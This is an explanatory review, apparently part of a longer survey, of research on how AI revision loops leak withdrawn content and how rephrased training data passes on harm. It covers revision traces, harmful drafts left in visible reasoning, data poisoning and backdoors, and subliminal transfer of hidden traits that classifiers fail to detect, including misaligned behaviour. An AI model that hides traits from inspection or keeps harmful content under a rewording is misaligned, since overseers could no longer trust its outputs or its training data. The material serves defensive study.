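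A likely reason is that the reply has two audiences. The person who asked for the change wants confirmation that it was made, while the recipient should not learn what the draft contained. A reviser in a critique loop is also responding to a critic, and confirming the edit is a natural response to an objection. If the loop runs for a fixed number of rounds, no critic reads the last revision, so any trace of the draft there would go unnoticed.

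### Traces in public conversations

Zhang and colleagues searched three public collections of conversations with AI assistants and found 26,753 in which a user asked for a revision. Of the revised replies, 2,363 (8.8%) contained a trace. The rate depended heavily on the request. In WildChat, the largest collection, it was 36.8% when the user withdrew an item and 5.4% when the user replaced one item with another. The search used keywords, so it may have missed other kinds of revision request.

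Some traces of the revision appeared in the text meant for the recipient. One user wanted a letter of recommendation without the candidate's personal achievements, and the letter ended with a note that it no longer mentioned them. A developer pasted a whole conversation into the public description of a code change, which published the earlier request along with the final version.

### What readers recovered

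The public conversations have no labels for the withdrawn items, so Zhang and colleagues built RevLeakBench to measure how often a recipient could work out what was missing. It has 100 writing tasks, including messages, business briefs and comments on software problems. In the main test, the user asks the model to include an item and then writes, "Actually, don't mention that one." Six models did each task twice, once in a conversation that contained all the source material and once as an agent that had to look it up in files.

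Traces appeared in 56.9% of the conversation replies and 50.3% of the agent replies. In conversations, the average rate ranged from about 30% for GPT-5.6 to about 76% for GLM-5.2. Most traces were in remarks before or after the requested text. Within the text itself, the rates were 4.6% for conversations and 13.8% for agents, which fell to 3.6% and 7.6% after a human check. The higher figures therefore apply when a person or program forwards the whole reply unedited.

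Zhang and colleagues distinguish three levels of trace. The examples below use the memo about buying Corran.

| Level | Example | Conversation replies | Agent replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying: states the item | "I have taken out the reference to Corran." | 14.7% | 12.3% |
| Descriptive: gives only its category | "I have taken out the company's name." | 14.2% | 11.4% |
| Process-only: reports a change | "I have taken that out." | 22.9% | 13.9% |

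These shares come from a rule-based scanner that found fewer than half of the identifying traces in a hand-labelled sample, so the first row is probably too low.

A reader model then saw only the delivered reply and tried to name the item the writer had left out. It succeeded for 13.7% of conversation replies and 13.4% of agent replies. The reader had no list of options, so lucky guesses are unlikely. It missed some items that human readers could name, and it lacked the background knowledge that would let a colleague identify Corran from "I have taken out the Norwegian company".

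Recovery also depended on the type of secret. The reader recovered 18.7% of withdrawn personal information but no passwords or access keys, even though 52.8% of the replies in the password and key tasks had a trace. Only six of the benchmark's 200 items were passwords or keys. "I removed the password" is little use to an intruder who needs the password itself. With hazardous information, naming the missing item may be enough to reveal it, as in "I have left out Linden's second, cooler bake." RevLeakBench contains no hazardous technical information, so it is unknown how often models would write such a sentence.

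### How much the revision history adds

Models also write sentences like these when nobody has withdrawn anything. In tasks with no instruction to leave out a particular item, the automatic check flagged 24.5% of replies. The raw rates therefore overstate the effect of revision. Zhang and colleagues added controls that kept the task, model and secret the same, and ran them with four of the models in conversations of equal length.

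When the user's first message said to leave the item out, 33.2% of replies had a trace of it, and the reader recovered it from 4.3%. When the same instruction came in the last message, the figures were 48.7% and 5.9%. When the user had first asked for the item and then withdrawn it, they were 64.6% and 14.7%. The late instruction thus accounts for about half of the increase in traces, but most of the increase in recoveries comes from introducing the item and then withdrawing it.

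A critique loop is more like another condition, in which the model included the item in its own draft and the user asked it to remove it. Traces were about as common as after a withdrawal, at 56%, but the reader recovered only 6% to 6.5% of the items. The comparison is imperfect because Zhang and colleagues could run this condition only when a model's draft happened to contain the item. Still, the lower figure is probably a better guide to how much a critique loop would leak.

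The way a critic phrases its objection may also matter. For summaries of sensitive documents, the original prompts cited disclosure policies, and 66.2% of replies had a trace. With plainer prompts that didn't mention the policies, the rate fell to 26.1%, and the share of items the reader recovered fell from 7.0% to 0.6%. Simpler wording produced no consistent change in two other kinds of task. Critics in safety loops often cite a rule, as in *Constitutional AI*, and this could encourage the reviser to report that it has complied.

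### Deleting the sentence that reports the edit

To check that the traces caused the leaks, Zhang and colleagues took 1,239 replies from which they could delete the trace without losing any required content. The reader recovered the secret from 303 of the original replies. After they deleted the sentence containing the trace, it recovered the secret from 24. When they instead deleted an unrelated sentence of similar length, it recovered the secret from 293.

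So nearly all of these leaks came from the report of the edit, not from clues elsewhere in the text. But the test doesn't show that the rest of each text was clean. The question was about what the writer had left out, so a reader might not mention a secret that was still plainly visible. A separate check found the withdrawn item elsewhere in 3.1% of all replies after a withdrawal. By either measure, the models usually removed the item, though this was easier than the task in most of the earlier experiments because the user had pointed to one specific item.

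### Separating the text from the notes about it

The deletion test suggests an obvious defence, which is to deliver the text without the remarks about how it changed. Zhang and colleagues compared several ways to do this against two warning prompts from earlier work. The table's columns give, in order, the conversation result, the agent result, and the percentage-point change in the share of replies that kept the required content when the same tasks were run with the defence rather than without it.

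| Defence | Secret recovered | Change in required content | Requests that produced a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% / 13.4% | – | 99.8% / 99.9% |
| Restrictive prompt | 4.9% / 10.5% | −3.3 / −5.4 | 100% / 99.7% |
| Recipient-based prompt | 2.7% / 10.1% | −4.9 / +2.2 | 100% / 99.7% |
| Separate field for the text | 0.1% / not tested | – | 82.2% / not tested |
| Main text only | 0.6% / 2.9% | +0.1 / −1.4 | 95.4% / 93.2% |
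| Filter that deletes traces | 1.3% / 3.1% | −0.3 / −0.1 | 98.1% / 97.7% |

The warning prompts worked much better in conversations than for agents, and most of them led models to leave out some required content. Asking the model to put the text for the recipient in a separate field almost eliminated leaks, but 17.8% of requests then produced no valid reply. DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced 165 of those 214 failures, so the method may suit models that follow a format reliably. Of the valid replies, 90.3% kept the required content.

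The last two methods edit the finished reply. One uses simple rules to find where the main text begins and ends, and delivers only that text. The other deletes each sentence the scanner identifies as a trace. The filter had the best overall result. Without a defence, 74.5% of requests produced a reply that kept the required content and did not reveal the secret. With the filter, the share was 84.8% in conversations and 81.3% for agents.

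That result depends on information a real system may not have. The filter used the benchmark's own list of names for each secret and a list of content it must not delete. A critique loop could supply the first list, since the critique already identifies what to remove, but for hazardous knowledge that list would also need protection.

Zhang and colleagues tried two simpler fixes, both plain instructions, on the four models that left the most traces. Telling a model that the user would forward its entire reply cut the trace rate from 59.8% to 36.4%. Telling it to return only the requested text, with no notes or explanations, cut the trace rate from 59.7% to 27.5% and the share of recovered secrets from 15.3% to 4.7%. Required content fell by 1.5 points, which could be due to chance.

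### Drafts and critiques in visible reasoning

Many current models reason in writing before they answer. In that reasoning, a model may draft a harmful answer, object to it and decide to refuse. The refusal is harmless, but the reasoning may still contain everything the model left out. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the refusal no longer keeps the risk contained if the reasoning is visible, stored in logs or passed to other software. *ReasoningShield* (2025) reported that almost all reasoning models at the time showed users their full reasoning.

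Li and colleagues tested 15 models on about 41,000 prompts each, drawn mostly from collections of harmful requests. Two language models scored the reasoning and the answer separately on 20 safety principles, from 1 (no concern) to 5 (severe). In 0.02% of cases for GPT-OSS-20B and 3.05% for the small model DeepMath-Zero-7B, the reasoning was seriously harmful but the answer was not. The rate was below 1% for 13 of the 15 models.

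The average score was worse for the reasoning than for the answer in every model, but never by more than 0.03 points. In six models, seriously harmful answers after reasoning that was not seriously harmful were more common than the reverse. These results support checking both the reasoning and the answer, but they don't suggest that reasoning models routinely write out dangerous material before refusing.

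Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, report much higher figures for five open models. The reasoning and the answer differed in safety in 0% to 26.2% of cases on one set of harmful prompts and in 5.8% to 22.4% on another. They counted violations of any severity and mismatches in both directions, although they describe unsafe reasoning before a safe answer as more common.

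Their measure may also miss some relevant harm. It counts reasoning as safe if one sentence recognises the harmful intent and uses that to refuse or change course, whatever the other sentences contain. A model that wrote out a full method and then decided to refuse would pass. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) similarly warns that one score for a whole stretch of reasoning can hide unsafe passages.

Labelling each sentence avoids this problem. In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,018 pieces of reasoning and classed 68.9% of the sentences as harmful. This figure doesn't show how common harmful sentences are in general, because they selected reasoning already known to be at least partly harmful. They also found seven prompts for which two models' outputs had different safety ratings. In two of the seven, the model whose output was rated safer had the larger share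 of harmful sentences in its reasoning, 62.5% against 41.7% in one case. Seven prompts are too few to estimate how often this happens.

There is also evidence that harmful reasoning behind a safe answer is uncommon. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open models. The reasoning was mostly safe, and when it became harmful, the answer tended to become harmful too. However, they scored both with an automatic moderation service from OpenAI. Kakkar and colleagues cite earlier findings that such tools can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when applied to reasoning, so some of the apparently safe reasoning may have been harmful.

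Kim and Kumar then trained a small model to deliberately explore harmful interpretations of a request before giving a safe answer. It refused fewer harmless requests than comparable models because it considered what the user might mean instead of refusing as soon as a request looked dangerous. Such a model produces harmful content in its reasoning by design, so its safety depends on keeping that reasoning from the user.

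A developer who wants to show the reasoning could try to filter it, but current filters are more accurate on answers. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models that detect unsafe content, and 14 did best on prompts, less well on answers and worst on reasoning. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the best filter for reasoning scored 84.3, compared with 86.1 for answers. The largest Qwen3Guard model scored 83.6 on answers but 75.7 on reasoning. Zhou and colleagues used a Qwen3Guard filter to judge reasoning, so their rates are somewhat less certain.

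The filters were far worse at finding the passage that made the reasoning unsafe. When Wu and colleagues compared the words each filter picked out with the words their annotators had marked, the best filter scored 14.9 out of 100. A filter for revision traces that cannot find the harmful passage has to withhold all of the reasoning instead of deleting one sentence and delivering the rest.

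## What models learn when trained on revised text

Harmful content that has only been rephrased does more damage as training data than as a single answer, because a model trained on it learns it as an example of a good reply and may write similar replies for all its users.

The problem is clearest when developers train on pairs of texts. Suppose a developer trains a model to prefer revised memos about the purchase of Corran to the original drafts. The model learns whatever distinguishes the revisions from the drafts. It learns to withhold the target if the revisions call it "one of the four companies on the shortlist", but to replace names with hints if they call it "a Nordic manufacturer". A few bad pairs among thousands might not matter, but a critic tends to miss the same kinds of harm each time, so the model can learn a consistent pattern from its mistakes.

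No study appears to have directly compared a model trained on revisions that only rephrase harmful content with one trained on revisions of the same drafts that remove it. Zhou's maths experiment is a partial parallel, since a model trained on its own verdicts learned to write wrong answers that it judged correct.

### Training a model to avoid a subject

In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) trained models on pairs of drafts and revisions. Their "pink elephant" is a subject that a chatbot is told to avoid, such as American universities for a chatbot that advises on British ones.

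Direct Principle Feedback skips Constitutional AI's second-stage comparisons of finished answers and instead pairs each draft with its revision, treating the revision as the better response.

The open model StableBeluga2 drafted each conversation by first planning how it would drift from a permitted subject to the forbidden one. The same model then criticised the chatbot's last reply and rewrote it to drop the forbidden subject. The model tended to leave the subject in when the plan was still in its context, so Castricato and colleagues hid the plan during critique and revision.

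The likely reason is that the plan required the forbidden subject while the revision prompt required its removal. Other loops may have the same problem. In Self-Refine, the reviser's prompt includes the original request and every earlier draft, so a harmful request might also lead the reviser to return to it.

Castricato and colleagues then discarded pairs in which the revision still mentioned the forbidden subject. Their filter compared spelling and used a small language model to compare meaning. It probably caught names more reliably than hints. The table shows how often each model mentioned the forbidden subject in test conversations.

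| Model | Without an instruction to avoid it | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes 7B, trained on the pairs | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes 13B, trained on the pairs | 34% | 15% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

Before training, the instruction did not help the OpenHermes models. Afterwards, it roughly halved their mentions of the subject. GPT-4 graded the replies and agreed with two human annotators on 98.5% and 94.5% of a sample of 200. It counted indirect mentions as well as direct ones, so the improvement is unlikely to come only from models replacing names with hints. But the rates combine both kinds of mention, so hints could make up a larger share of the remaining failures than before training.

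### Rewriting poisoned examples

Developers can also use revision to clean data that someone has tampered with. In *data poisoning*, an attacker adds examples to a training set so that the model learns harmful behaviour. Some attacks create a *backdoor*, which makes the behaviour appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) had a model rewrite every example before training, then measured how often the attacks still worked.

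In their method, the rewriter receives the training example, general safety instructions, and the most similar examples from a collection of text known to be safe. The table compares this rewriter with others that received no safe examples. The figures are averages for four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Treatment of the training data | Success of attacks with a trigger | Success of attacks without a trigger |
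|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 69.1% |
| Plain paraphrase | 41.0% | 61.9% |
| Rewrite with an older security prompt | 42.9% | 44.4% |
| Rewrite with new safety instructions | 40.2% | 59.8% |
| Same instructions plus similar safe examples | 30.7% | 31.1% |

Plain paraphrase worked much better against triggers. A trigger often depends on exact wording, so a paraphrase may destroy it by accident. In the attacks without a trigger, the harm was in what the examples taught, which a faithful paraphrase preserves. The two Llama models even complied with slightly more harmful requests after training on paraphrased data than after training on the untouched poisoned data.

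Halloran and Bhatt argue that the rewriter infers from its context whether to produce safe or malicious text, and that safe examples make safe text more likely. Bayes' rule expresses the idea:

odds of safe text with the examples = odds without them × (probability of the examples in a safe context / their probability in a malicious one)

If the odds are even at first and the examples are three times as likely in a safe context as in an unsafe one, the chance of a safe rewrite rises from 50% to 75%. Halloran and Bhatt present a theorem that safe examples always raise this chance. In the formula above, this is true only if the ratio is greater than one, which is plausible for examples chosen because they are safe. The theorem does not specify the size of the gain.

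The examples also show the rewriter how safe text on a similar subject is phrased, so it can replace the harmful content instead of rewording it.

When Halloran and Bhatt applied the rewriting to a clean training set, the resulting models' average scores on seven standard tests stayed the same or rose slightly. But the rewriting was an incomplete defence against attacks without a trigger. After the best rewriting, the four models still complied with an average of 31.1% of harmful requests, compared with 13.1% before the attacks.

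### Training on detoxified hate speech

*Detoxification for LLM* describes a similar test with a collection of hate speech. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters rewrote the texts while a smaller model, trained on the hate speech, also predicted each next word. When the smaller model gave a word a much higher probability than the rewriter did, the system made that word less likely to appear in the rewrite. The system produced several versions of each text and kept the one with the best combined score for low toxicity and similarity to the original.

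The researchers then trained four older models on the rewritten texts and had each model write 25 continuations of every test prompt. They counted how often at least one of the 25 was toxic, according to the classifier Detoxify. The rate fell from 54% to 18% for GPT2-XL, from 59% to 16% for Llama 2 7B, from 79% to 16% for OPT-6.7B and from 59% to 13% for Falcon-7B. It also fell below 20% for all four models on toxic prompts about disability, a category the researchers had left out of the training texts.

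A prompt alone was far less effective. GPT2-XL's toxicity rate fell from 54% to 48% after training on text from a rewriter that was only instructed to remove toxicity, and to 26% when the system also suppressed toxic words. The two sets of rewrites scored almost the same for similarity to the originals, 0.845 and 0.847, so a developer who checked only that score could not have told that one set was much better to train on.

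These results may overstate how much harm the rewriting removed, because Detoxify both selected the rewrites and graded the trained models. The models may have kept implicit harm that Detoxify cannot detect.

The models' writing also became more repetitive, which could account for part of the drop in the toxicity rate even if a typical continuation is no less toxic. For GPT2-XL, the measure of variety in word pairs fell from 0.43 to 0.22. If each of 25 independent continuations has a 3% chance of being toxic, the chance that at least one is toxic is 53% (1 − 0.97²⁵), but if all 25 are nearly identical, it is close to 3%.

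The study compared the models before and after training on the rewrites and found that the training made them less toxic. It did not compare them with models trained on the unedited hate speech, so it doesn't show how much toxicity they would have learned from that text.

### Filtering a corpus more than once

Developers can avoid laundering by deleting harmful documents instead of rewriting them. *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (Young, 2026) proposes repeating this deletion. A developer trains a model on a collection of documents, has it score each one against written principles, and deletes those it scores as too harmful. A new model then trains on the remaining documents and filters them again.

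If the rounds remove shares p₁, p₂ and so on of the harmful documents still present, the share left after n rounds is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

In Young's example, the first round removes 80% and the second removes half of the remaining 20%, so the two rounds together remove 90%.

The process eventually settles because no round adds documents, and the newest model then accepts everything it was trained on. But this guarantees only that the model is consistent with its training data. If the principles are vague or wrong, the final collection will have the same faults.

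Young expects later rounds to be less effective because the obvious cases disappear first. The formula allows for this. As in a revision loop, however, harm falls towards zero only if later models can detect what earlier ones missed. Young suggests that models trained on cleaner data may be better at spotting harmful text because it will be unusual compared with their training data. They might also be worse at it because they were trained on fewer examples. The paper contains no experiments, so this is an open question.

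Documents that are harmless individually can also be dangerous together. Young's example is a chemistry textbook, a hardware catalogue and a logistics tutorial that together help someone make a dangerous substance. After repeated filtering, such combinations make up a larger share of the remaining risk, and people who check documents one at a time would not notice them.

Young also gives a limit on how much useful material is lost:

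share of useful documents lost ≤ share of harmful documents removed × (dual-use documents / useful documents)

The formula gives the average loss of useful documents when a filter removes harmful documents at random, not an upper limit. Suppose there are 1,000 useful documents and 100 harmful ones, with 50 documents in both groups. If a filter removes half of the harmful documents, the formula gives a loss of 2.5% of the useful ones, but the loss is 5% if the filter removes exactly the 50 dual-use documents. A filter that also deletes harmless documents by mistake would lose more.

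### Traits that pass through harmless text

A model can also acquire a trait from text that contains no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called *subliminal learning*, in 2025. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises one of their experiments, in which a "teacher" model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A "student" copy of the model, trained on those numbers, then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned behaviour also passed from teacher to student, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

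Gisler and colleagues tested whether a trait could pass through faithful paraphrases, a setup closer to a revision loop. They used GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. They instructed the teacher to love a particular animal and had it reword sentences on unrelated subjects. A second model scored how well each paraphrase preserved the original meaning, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1.

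Students trained on the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 points more often, and eagles 11.1 points more often, than students trained on paraphrases by a neutral teacher. The effects for elephants and wolves were between 2 and 3 points, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant. The transfer was about as strong when the sentences insulted the animal. Students of a dolphin-loving teacher that had paraphrased criticism of dolphins still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often.

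The teacher added the preference through its choice of words. This differs from laundering, because the original sentences had no hidden preference and a person who reads the paraphrases learns nothing harmful. A reviser could also add a preference to training data this way, even if it removed everything the critic objected to. The risk may be greatest when a developer trains another copy of a model on its revisions, as in Constitutional AI, because the clearest evidence for subliminal learning comes from teachers and students that started as the same model.

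Other experiments have extended the finding. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a preference for tigers passed through paraphrased text to Llama 3.1 8B, and traces the preference to a single direction in the model's internal states. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student already had some of this ability, so the result does not show that harmless text can teach a model entirely new skills.

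Paraphrasing by a different model offers only partial protection. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) studied deliberate attacks and found that planted preferences usually weakened but mostly persisted after another model had paraphrased every answer. The changes ranged from a 54-point fall (78% to 24%) to a 16-point rise (36% to 52%).

A critic that reads the text may have little chance of finding such a trait. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers written by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from numbers written by a neutral teacher. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An inference test on the text would probably miss the trait too. To find it, the tester would have to train a model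 on the revised data and examine its behaviour.

### When the transfer weakens or disappears

Subliminal learning depends heavily on the model and the trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the original result with open models. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for a student of a neutral teacher. But Ministral 8B showed almost no effect, and Qwen became less likely to name some of the animals its teacher favoured. Transfer was also weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers.

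The method of training may matter even more. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by keeping a model's original weights fixed and training a small addition to them. Subliminal learning was strongest when the addition was of medium size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights.

The trait also depended on context. In one test, Qwen named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the same standard opening instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% with none. Its rate before training was 8.9%. A trait this sensitive to context would often not appear in use, but a safety test with different instructions from those used in training could also miss it.

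Nief and colleagues' experiments used number sequences and open models. Gisler and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 nano through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not disclose the training method, so it is unclear whether the same explanation applies to their paraphrases. Developers who train all of a model's weights may face less risk from subliminal learning, but the model would still learn any harmful content that revision had only rephrased.

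Changing the prompts in the training data does not reliably prevent transfer from teacher to student. According to Gisler and colleagues, an earlier study by Schrodi and colleagues found weaker transfer when the student's prompts were worded differently from the teacher's. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) paraphrased the prompts for maths problems but left the teacher's answers unchanged, and the students still picked up the teacher's preference in many cases.

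Yanagisawa and colleagues had more success with a change to the training itself. They added a penalty for moving away from the original model:

training loss = error on the examples + λ × distance from the original model

The distance measures how much the two models' predictions differ for each next word. The weight λ was 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then fell steadily to zero. This restrained the student early on, when it tended to pick up the trait, and left it freer to learn the task later.

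Across five models trained on maths solutions, the average probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal rose by 3.3 percentage points with ordinary training and 0.9 with the penalty. Maths accuracy improved almost as much with the penalty (22.2 points on average) as without it (23.0), although Llama 3 8B gained 7.3 points less with the penalty. Developers can use the method without knowing which trait the data carries. However, the tests covered only animal preferences and a habit of answering in French, so they do not show whether the penalty would also stop misaligned behaviour.
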